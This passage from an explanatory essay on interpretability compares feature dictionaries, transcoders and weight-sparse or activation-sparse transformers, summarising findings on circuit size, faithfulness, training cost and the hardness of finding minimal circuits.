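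The dictionary reconstructed the output well, with a normalized squared error of only 0.038. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest dictionary vector was 0.465, where 1 means the same direction. A *transcoder*, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a feature list describes the parts a model uses.

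The list may not be necessary for tracing network circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and using the neurons requires no second network.

A network circuit can also predict the right outputs while misdescribing how the network computes them. *Cross-layer transcoders* replace a model's layers with features that can each contribute to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that they can represent a computation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations. This sum matches the model's behaviour, but an engineer who relied on it to predict the effect of removing an intermediate step could be badly wrong.

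When a compiled circuit exists, it is the best of the three for answering the safety query, because only it covers every input. Nobody can build one for a large language model. Feature lists and network circuits help engineers decide where to look in such a model, but they don't reduce the computation needed to answer the safety query.

### Models trained to be easier to analyse

Developers can train a model that is easier to explain instead of explaining a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tried this with models trained to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

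The researchers then looked for the smallest network circuit that could handle each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits built from autoencoder features had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

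Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested. The model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list should dilute the average, tested this, and found that the model failed on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The idea of asking about long lists came from understanding the mechanism. No standard list of queries would have included that question, and a program that only answers queries would not have suggested it.

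Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to be as efficient. The team had also not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of three network circuits. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the computation needed for training "a terrible cost", which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

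Researchers can avoid replacing the ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* that translate the activity of one into that of the other. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type of mark.

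Sparse weights alone do not make the hard queries tractable. In the network that Adolfi and colleagues built to encode the clique problem, each edge neuron takes input from only two node neurons. For a graph with 3,000 nodes and many edges, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, as in OpenAI's sparsest models. Finding a small sufficient circuit in this kind of network is still NP-complete. Any advantage of sparse models must therefore come from what training produces, and only experiments can measure it.

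Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller network circuits, but found that the search can produce circuits the model does not use. In one test, Drori replaced the correct pronouns in a task with nonsense, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a network circuit with over 95% accuracy, though it used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

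In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for network circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost never right. Drori attributes this to the search method rather than sparse training, and suspects that setting removed parts to zero made the results less faithful. Gao and colleagues used averages instead.

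Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write short programs that predict where in a text the weight matters. A program passes if restoring the weight only at the predicted positions undoes at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The program must also pass reliably on new text and pick out no more than half of all positions. Each program is a small explanation that anyone can test on more text.

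| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps a great deal by this measure, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. A description also specifies only when a weight matters, not what the weight does in those cases.

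Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights, which seems to have a smaller downside. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, compared with 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its chosen word, with a median of 12 neurons.

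To match the ordinary model, the sparse one needed eight times as many neurons per layer. Across 35 models, the prediction error followed

$$L \approx 1.70 \cdot M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the relative width of the layers and $K$ the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error the same. All of these models have only five layers and learned from short children's stories, so the price for a model with the abilities of current language models is unknown.
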